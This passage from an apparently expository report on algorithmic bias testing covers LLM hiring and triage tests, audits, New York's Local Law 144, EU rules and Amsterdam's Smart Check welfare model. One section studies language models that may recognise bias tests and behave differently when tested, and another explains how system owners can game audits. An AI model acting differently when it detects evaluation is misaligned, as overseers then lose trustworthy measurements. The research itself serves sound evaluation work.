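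Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2. In triage, urgency ratings differed by 0.003 on a five-point scale.

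These results don't rule out the earlier findings. The triage test used names to signal race, while Wang and colleagues stated it outright. The hiring prompts were short and contained no company details, so they did not repeat the conditions under which Karvonen and Marks found bias. Each field also had only 12 invented profiles, taken from *AgentFairBench* (2026), and few of them may have been borderline cases.

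### When a model can recognise the test

If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a bias test, a clean result may apply only to tests. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for financial help. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the requests also described different problems, which disguised the comparison, it gave equal amounts only 2% of the time. The average gap in funding between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121.

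Lukk's possible explanations are that the models recognised the test, that they had learned to respond in a certain way to prompts that resemble published bias tests, or that they correctly treated identical requests equally. Chance could also account for part of the increase, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Payments varied more in the disguised test, which would raise this average even without bias.

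Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether models recognized bias tests by showing them their earlier prompts and asking what each was for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the obvious side-by-side comparisons as fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When the question was multiple choice, they labeled 70% of the disguised comparisons as bias tests, but also 74% of prompts with no demographic comparison, so the answer options probably suggested a bias test.

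The models ranked the candidates equally in every obvious comparison. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they usually called those prompts bias tests too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models ranked the candidates equally because they recognised a test or because the applications were otherwise identical.

Wording that makes a prompt resemble a test can change the result. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured which pronouns six open models used for a person with a certain physical feature, such as long hair. Adding instructions or mentioning gender made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The researchers don't claim that the models knew they were being tested.

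Models can recognise obvious bias tests, and test-like wording can shift measured bias, but these studies do not show that recognising a test reduces bias. A more direct experiment would keep the cases the same and change only a sentence saying whether the decision is real or part of a test.

Testers can reduce the risk that a model will recognize a bias test by sending each version in a separate request, as Wang and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks did. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models saw one application at a time, they never described the request as a bias test in their own words. Even prompts that explicitly warn against discrimination don't always hide bias, and Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps with such prompts.

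## Independent audits and audits required by law

Developers and the organisations that use their systems run most of the tests described so far, and both have reasons to want a good result. An independent auditor has less at stake, although the system's owner often pays for the audit and decides what the auditor may see.

### What an auditor can see

| Access | What the auditor can do | Bias this can reveal | What can stay hidden |
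|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare decisions between groups, or submit test cases | Unequal selection rates, different answers to matched cases | Unequal error rates, faulty labels |
| Outputs and data | Also count errors by group, check labels against a second source and look for shortcuts | Unequal error rates, gaps in the sample, some faulty labels | How the model arrives at its answers |
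| Model internals as well | Also test parts of the model separately | Use of hidden clues to a protected attribute | Label errors that no second source exposes, and the way staff use the outputs |

An auditor who sees only outputs can reach the wrong conclusion even if the algorithm's owner is honest. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the care-management algorithm, Black patients made up about 12% of all patients but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically for extra care. An auditor comparing only these figures would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Health records exposed the bias, and access to the model's internals could not have replaced them, because the model was predicting cost, as its developer intended.

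Access to a model's internals helps more when the auditor wants to know whether the model uses a hidden clue. Karvonen and Marks needed it to find traces of race and gender in language models. Owners often refuse this access to protect trade secrets. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise from Casper and colleagues that lets auditors run any tests they like through a remote connection without seeing the model's parameters.

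### Passing an audit without being fair

A tool's owner who supplies the data for an audit can pick a flattering sample. Suppose a tool selects 5 percentage points fewer women than men, and the measured gap has a standard error of 4 points. About one sample in ten will then show no gap or a gap in women's favour. An owner who can choose among ten separate samples has roughly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one such sample. Researchers call this practice discrimination-hacking. Trying data from several time periods has a similar effect.

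The owner can also change the model after the audit, which shows only how one version handled certain cases. The owner could retrain the model to give the same answers in those cases and different answers elsewhere, and an auditor who repeated the original tests would not detect the change. New test cases could expose it, but only if the auditor tests the model again. Developers also update models for ordinary reasons, and an update can introduce unintended bias.

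An owner might falsify answers during the audit. Ajarra and Basu designed their auditing method, which uses "bias probes", partly for this situation.

### How bias probes work

The method estimates the largest difference in selection rates between any two groups. It also tries to reveal little about the model, because an auditor who can ask about thousands of individuals could use the answers to build a copy. The auditor therefore submits one person from each group, and the owner reports only how the decisions differ. With two groups, the answer is

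f(x₁, x₂) = h(x₁) − h(x₂)

where h is 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if it does not. Unlike in a matched-prompt test, the two people need not be similar. The average answer equals the gap in selection rates however the auditor pairs them. If 100 random pairs produce 30 answers of +1, 10 of −1 and 60 of 0, the estimated gap is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.20.

This only partly protects the model. An answer of 0 doesn't show whether the model selected both people or neither, but +1 means that it selected the first and rejected the second. In the example, 40 of the 100 answers reveal both decisions.

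To ask fewer questions, the auditor starts with a set of candidate rules, called probes, each of which predicts the answer for every possible pair. The auditor draws pairs at random, asks only about those on which the remaining probes disagree, and discards every probe that predicted wrongly. The auditor can then use any surviving probe to estimate the gap and show where it is widest. In the COMPAS data, for instance, the estimated disparities were larger for non-white people with several previous arrests.

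Ajarra and Basu prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of pairs. Each wrong prediction is off by at most 2 (+1 instead of −1), so the rule's average answer is within 2ε of the true gap. With ε = 0.01, it is within 2 percentage points. The proof assumes that one of the candidates matches the owner's real model.

To model a dishonest owner, the researchers assume that the owner follows the auditor's running estimate and decides when to interfere. Whatever has happened so far, the chance that the owner tampers with the next answer is at most p. The auditor protects the estimate by replacing each question with R questions about similar pairs and taking the most common answer:

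R = 2 / (1 − 2β)² × ln(2N/δ), where β = p + ρ − pρ

Here N is the number of questions needed when the owner is honest, and ρ is the largest chance that a similar pair has a different true answer. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, each question needs 79 repetitions if p is 0.2, and 1,082 if p is 0.4. If β reaches one-half, the most common answer may be false, and the method fails.

In a simulated attack with p = 0.4, on a model trained on COMPAS data, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The owner could not conceal the gap in any of five runs. A rival method that reconstructs the whole model made no error when the owner was honest, but its error rose to 0.074 under attack, and the owner concealed the gap in 20% of runs. The researchers trained the audited models themselves on small public datasets, so these results don't show how well the method would work against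 a real company.

A model's owner could defeat any audit based only on questioning the model by using a separate, fair model to answer the auditor. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that fully controlled their emissions only during tests. To catch this, the auditor needs evidence from the live system, such as records of real decisions.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The main test of compulsory audits so far is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

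The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Each group's rate is then compared with the highest:

impact ratio = group's rate / highest rate of any group

In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, but could still face a claim under discrimination law.

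Like a matched-prompt test, the impact ratio needs no labels, but it can't show whether a tool rejects a larger share of qualified people in one group than in another. The median also poorly reflects how employers use scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1 for both groups. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

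### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. A missing audit is hard to interpret, because the employer may have broken the law or may have decided that the law does not cover its tools.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for a longer period and collected 116 audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated screening, though the law doesn't necessarily cover that kind of screening.

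In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. The 53% figure is compatible with the result in *Null Compliance*, where 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 17 independent ratios has about a 50% chance of containing at least one such ratio.

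Missing data make the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all x missing applicants belonged to one group:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios with enough information could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others,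 the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real applicants. The law allows invented or simulated "test data" when an employer has too few records, and one auditor used a random-number function to generate scores. Another test dataset produced equal selection rates for every group. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted about tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some results.

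### Faults in the law and in compliance

Many of these problems come from the law itself. The city's regulations cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a résumé can conclude that it needs no audit. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition and the decision to leave out age, disability and pregnancy.

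The law also lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often leaves out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. It doesn't define what access an auditor must have, and auditors have reported trouble getting the data they need. The city keeps no public register of audits. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies.

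Employers and auditors also made mistakes in following the rules. The rules require the date when the employer began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the highest rate is the denominator. Some auditors had used a different denominator.

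The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. The state comptroller, New York's chief financial auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and that 75% of the reviewers' test calls were misrouted.

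*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary of the review, reports that the department had checked 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the department had received two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants may not know that a tool scored them, so few can be expected to complain, and a department that waits for complaints will miss most violations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

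### The European Union's rules

Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act regulates the data behind a system more closely. It requires developers of AI that the law classes as high-risk to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take measures against any they find. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. Under this rule, the developer of a care-management algorithm would have to address whether cost is a good measure of illness.

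Checking for bias often requires information that EU data protection law restricts, such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets developers use such data when a bias check strictly requires them and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. Keeping the data from other parties could make it harder for an outside auditor to verify the result.

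An earlier version of this permission covered only developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI, but doesn't require these groups to check for bias. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep the permission narrow, the National Law Review reports.

The amendment also postponed the duties themselves. As of December 2026, the dates are:

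| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | Already in force |
| Data duties for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Data duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

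Hiring and credit systems were originally due to comply by 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. Private companies' systems already in use on the new dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, developers will assess their own compliance. The Act therefore usually requires no independent audit, although it requires more checking of data than New York does.

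### US health care and state laws

A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. From May 2025, it required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, national origin or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It did not require an independent audit. A hospital that looks only for these inputs could miss a tool that disadvantages a group through a proxy for one of them.

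Another federal rule required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they had assessed fairness. In December 2025 the US health department proposed to drop that requirement.

In 2024, Colorado passed one of the broadest state AI laws. As passed, it required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, and yearly impact assessments by organisations that use such AI. Lawmakers later postponed the original start date of February 2026. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't require audits.

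California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, don't require bias tests either, but they make tests, or the lack of them, relevant evidence in discrimination lawsuits. This gives employers a reason to test even without inspections. State regulators have since increased their scrutiny of hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

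### False assurance or useful measurement

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none because it makes an untested tool look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A rejected applicant who reads such a verdict may decide not to complain.

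Supporters can answer that, without the law, most of these companies would probably have published no selection rates by race. The published figures let outsiders find low impact ratios, calculate the possible effect of missing data and notice that different employers had posted the same results. The law also affected employers who published nothing, some of whom stopped using automated tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because recruiters can be biased too, and the law doesn't require employers to audit them.

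The New York evidence supports the critics' view of audit verdicts and the supporters' view of published numbers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit before they use a tool, publish the results in a standard format and show how much missing data could change those results. They also want clear rules for any overall verdict.

Better measurement would not settle what a system's owner must do after a bad result. British police leaders, for example, went back to a lower face-search threshold even though they knew about the bias.

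## Why a system that passed its tests can become biased in use

In November 2023, officials in Amsterdam abandoned a model for checking welfare applications after a bad result in a pilot, although they had tested it for bias, corrected the bias they found and tested it again. The city gave journalists its code and ran the journalists' tests on its own records, so outsiders can follow the case in unusual detail. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis.

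### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city built a model called Smart Check to do the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

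Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The developers left out gender, nationality and likely proxies for them, such as postal codes. They also removed age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and advocates, which wanted the city to drop the whole project.

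The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether a case had been worth investigating, and the city admitted that staff could interpret this in different ways. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The model therefore learned from people caseworkers already suspected, and then had to score everyone who applied.

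### The city's measure of fairness

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to compare groups by their false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. The table shows the first model's results for this and three other measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
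| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (1 − precision) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the first three measures, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. By the last, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The gap is also much smaller on the city's measure (4 points) than in the false positive rate (18 points). The two are related by

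false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures in the table imply a base rate of about 60% for non-Dutch people and 47% for Dutch people. A group with a higher base rate has proportionally fewer people who could be flagged by mistake, which lowers its false positive share.

The city's measure is easier to calculate, though, because it requires outcomes only for the people flagged, plus a count of everyone else. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the people it never investigated had done nothing wrong.

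### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch people were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

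The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality. A common version of this method takes the number of cases with the same group and label that one would expect if group and label were unrelated, and divides it by the actual number to get the weight for each of those cases. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have a positive label. If group and label were unrelated, each group would have 50 positive cases. Positive Western cases therefore get a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, and positive non-Western cases get 50/60 = 0.83. Negative cases get 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. After weighting, both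 groups appear to have a base rate of 50%.

The correction worked on the data the city had. The share of false positives was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the other gaps. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

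Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model biased against a narrower group, such as women with a migration background, and that nobody would easily notice.

### The 2023 pilot

In the pilot, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, both the reverse of the first test.

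Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigated application warranted investigation barely changed. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently. Pulitzer Center describes a parallel human review, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city without a direct comparison. The register supports Lighthouse Reports' account, since it says staff checked applications only after the model had sorted them.

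The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate.

### What could have reversed the bias

The threshold was probably too low. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, if the scores were accurate on training data in which about half the cases were positive. If only 7% of applicants are worth investigating, the odds have to be adjusted:

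odds in practice = 1.27 × (0.07/0.93) / (0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.10

This is a probability of about 9%. An applicant would need a score of about 0.93 to have an even chance of being worth investigating. The calculation uses the caseworkers' flagging rate in place of the unknown true base rate, but it shows how a threshold that suits past investigations can flag far too many new applicants. Lighthouse Reports also suspects the threshold and notes that the city could easily have raised it. A low threshold explains the extra investigations better than it explains the reversal.

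The change in base rate doesn't explain the reversal either. Suppose the reweighted model had a false positive share of 15% in both groups on the original data. With base rates of 60% and 47%, its false positive rates would be about 37% for non-Dutch people and 28% for Dutch people. If the base rate then fell to 7% in both groups and nothing else changed, the false positive shares would be 35% and 26%. The model would have been biased against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found the opposite.

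But new applicants could have differed from past ones in other ways. For example, several addresses on file might indicate an error among people whom caseworkers already suspected, but among applicants in general they might mostly indicate frequent moves. If Dutch applicants moved more often, they would get more false alarms.

Reweighting could have contributed too. It corrects for a difference between groups in the training cases, which caseworkers had selected. If that difference was smaller among all applicants, the same weights would overcorrect. Running the first model on the pilot applications would help distinguish overcorrection from a change in the population, but the comparison would be limited because staff mainly checked the applications the second model had flagged.

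Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened the gap. The model never received an applicant's nationality, so the new weights could change its scores only through the 15 features, whose values also differ between other groups. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Subjective labels could reverse the measured bias even if the model treated the groups the same way as before. A false positive here is an application that an employee reviewed and judged not worth investigating. If the employees in the pilot were stricter or more lenient with some applicants than the employees in the first test were, the measured bias would change. The gaps in the pilot were in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, but this could be a coincidence.

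### Could it have been chance?

The percentages in the table above give a rough idea of how many people the test included. The smallest group that fits the figures for non-Dutch applicants is 345 people, of whom the model flagged 183, 61 of them wrongly. For Dutch applicants, the smallest close fit is 292 people, of whom the model flagged 101, 40 of them wrongly. The true groups could be a multiple of these sizes.

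With groups this small, the gap of 4.0 points in the false positive share has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 9.6. The bias between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants that the city set out to correct could therefore have been due to chance, by the city's own measure. Even with groups twice as large, the interval would just reach zero. The false positive rate would have given the city firmer evidence of bias, because the gap in that rate has an interval of about 7 to 29 points.

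The uncertainty in the pilot depends on how often the model wrongly flagged people. Suppose the 1,600 applicants included 800 women and 800 men. If the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the interval for the gap would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. If it wrongly flagged 24.4% of the women and 20% of the men, the relative difference would still be 22%, but the interval would run from 0.3 to 8.5 points, just excluding zero.

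Successfully correcting a bias also makes the measured gap more likely to reverse direction. If the true gap between two groups is close to zero, chance will make the measured gap favour each group about half the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the nationality results, because Lighthouse Reports describes the pilot gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial.

The records aren't enough to settle the question. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new results for the reweighted model supported the same conclusions as its bias report, but the figures differed by more than rounding error. The most likely explanation is a badly set threshold combined with some mixture of overcorrection, a different population and chance.

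### Reducing one bias need not increase another

Lighthouse Reports argues that a trade-off between fairness measures was mathematically guaranteed, so reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This claim goes further than Chouldechova's formula, which only rules out equality on all the measures at once when base rates differ. A developer can still narrow several of the gaps between groups at the same time.

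Suppose a model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 people have the condition, and the model flags 400 of them along with 200 healthy people. In group B, 200 people have it, and the model flags 160 of them along with 40 healthy people. The developer then adds a better measurement that removes 100 of group A's false alarms.

| Gap between groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
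| False positive rate | 35 points | 15 points |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 13 points | 0 points |
| Share of the group flagged | 40 points | 30 points |

All three gaps shrink, and recall stays at 80% in both groups. A developer has to trade one measure against another only when no more improvements of this kind are available. In Amsterdam, the reweighting widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. This resulted from the city's choice of method and its data, and better features or more reliable labels might have avoided it.

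### When the population changes

Smart Check's move from past investigations to all applicants is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. The base rate or the mix of people may change, or the same feature may mean something different. Any of these changes can affect one group more than another.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect disease, mainly in chest X-rays, and used several methods to reduce performance gaps between patient groups. The methods worked on new images from the hospital that had supplied the training data, but the models with the smallest gaps there were often no longer the fairest on images from other hospitals. Choosing models that encoded less information about patients' demographics gave better results at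 new sites.

Those models were mostly conventional image classifiers. Newer models learn from X-rays paired with doctors' reports, which developers hoped would help them work in more places. The later study *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested such models on X-rays from several countries and found that they still missed disease more often in marginalised groups than radiologists did. The gaps were larger for some combined groups, such as Black women. A hospital therefore can't rely on a fairness test from elsewhere, even for a newer model.

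### When people respond differently to the same score

A model can also have unequal effects because of how staff use it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores to help decide who should await trial in jail. The change benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within a single county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

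In an invented example, a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. After judges start using the scores, release rates for both groups rise by 10 percentage points in the rural county and 2 points in the urban one. Across both counties, the increase is 7.1 points for white defendants and 3.3 points for Black defendants. Testing the scores on stored records could not have predicted this difference, because the records contain no information about how each judge would respond to the scores.

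Human discretion can also improve a decision. Judges sometimes override a score because a young defendant is less culpable, a factor the score ignores. In one study that Narayanan cites, about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it lacked. Amsterdam trained its staff not to accept Smart Check's flags automatically, but a bias test of the model alone can't show whether such training works equally well for all applicants.

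### When only flagged people have known outcomes

If nobody investigates an application, an error in it may never come to light. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and because of it, a false difference between groups can last indefinitely.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a benefit, and 10% of each group make a serious error. In the first year, staff investigate 200 people at random from group A and 100 from group B. They find 20 errors in group A and 10 in group B, and record everyone else as error-free. The recorded error rate is therefore 2% for group A and 1% for group B.

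If the agency divides the next year's 300 investigations in proportion to these rates, group A again gets 200 and group B gets 100. The new records show the same difference, which seems to confirm the old ones. If the agency instead investigates 250 people in group A, because that group appears riskier, and 50 in group B, the recorded rates become 2.5% and 0.5%. Group A now appears five times as likely to make errors, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

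Dividing errors by investigations instead of by applicants would give the correct rate of 10% in both groups. This works here only because staff chose people at random within each group. Real caseworkers investigate people who look suspicious, and they may require stronger grounds in one group than in another.

An agency can break the cycle by investigating a random sample of people whom the model did not flag. If it checked 200 of these people from each group, it would expect to find about 20 errors in each. But this would subject people to intrusive checks without grounds for suspicion, which is the harm that Amsterdam wanted to reduce. According to the Algorithm Register, unflagged applications in the pilot went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them for investigation. Errors that the model missed were therefore found only if an employee noticed something.

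### When a general-purpose model gets a new job

Smart Check had one purpose, so its developers could at least decide what to test. A general-purpose model that performs equally well for all groups when summarising job applications may not do so when an employer later uses it to rank the applications.

The same errors can also do more harm in a new setting. Raman and colleagues give the example of speech recognition software, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a private dictation app, the speaker can correct the text. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the mistakes may enter the official record and affect a judgment.

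Raman and colleagues therefore separate fairness into three levels: the model's outputs, the decisions people make with them, and the combined effect of many such decisions on society. They doubt that a company can ensure fairness in advance by curating its training data, because researchers don't yet understand well how development choices affect later uses. They want companies to disclose whom they supply with models, or at least enough information for outside researchers to study the effects. Disclosure would help people find new uses sooner, though only after those uses have begun.

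### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, draws a more radical conclusion from cases like Kentucky. He argues that the question "Is this algorithm fair?" can mean two things. It can be about the algorithm's statistical properties, which are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Or it can be about whether people get fair decisions, which depends on the whole process, including the officials, the rules and the means of appeal. Examining the algorithm alone can't answer the second question, so he considers it a category error to look for fairness there.

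Narayanan also thinks that comparing groups leaves out important harms. A hiring test that measures nothing relevant to the job can reject men and women at equal rates and still waste everyone's time. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, but he considers the root problem to be a lack of procedural protection, such as a way to appeal. Equal error rates would have spread the false accusations more evenly, but they would not have given parents a way to contest them.

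One reply is that a faulty part can make the whole process unfair, and may be the easiest part to repair. Changing the label removed most of the racial bias in the care-management algorithm's scores, without reforming the hospitals that used it. Narayanan accepts that statistical measures can be useful for diagnosis, and lists a few cases where companies or police forces fixed or withdrew a biased tool. But he objects to treating the measures as requirements that a system can satisfy.

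Unlike a diagnostic, a requirement commits officials to act. Smart Check's developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias found in the first test. Without a stated limit, the city might have found reasons to continue, since it had already spent about €500,000. But meeting a numerical limit is weak evidence of fairness if the limit covers only the model, as Amsterdam's later results showed.

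An assessment of the whole process must also cover the people the model would have replaced. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city was still choosing a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

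## Silent trials, pilots and monitoring in live use

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 applications before relying on it for everyone, and learned that its bias had reversed. A hospital could take smaller steps, first running a model without showing anyone the results, then letting one ward use it, then several, then the whole hospital.

Running a pilot slowly can limit harm because outcomes often arrive late. If an analyst needs 400 cases to detect a bias, the system will affect those 400 people at any pace, but it also keeps handling new cases while the analyst waits for the last results. If each outcome takes six months to become known, a system that handles 200 cases a month will handle another 1,200 during that wait, while one that handles 20 a month will handle only 120. However, the slower pilot takes 26 months to produce an answer instead of eight.

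### Silent trials

In a silent trial, developers freeze the model, run it on live records where they intend to use it, and hide its predictions from staff. According to *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running these trials in pathology laboratories, developers can check how accurate the model is on current patients, whether the data it needs are available, and whether its predictions arrive early enough to act on.

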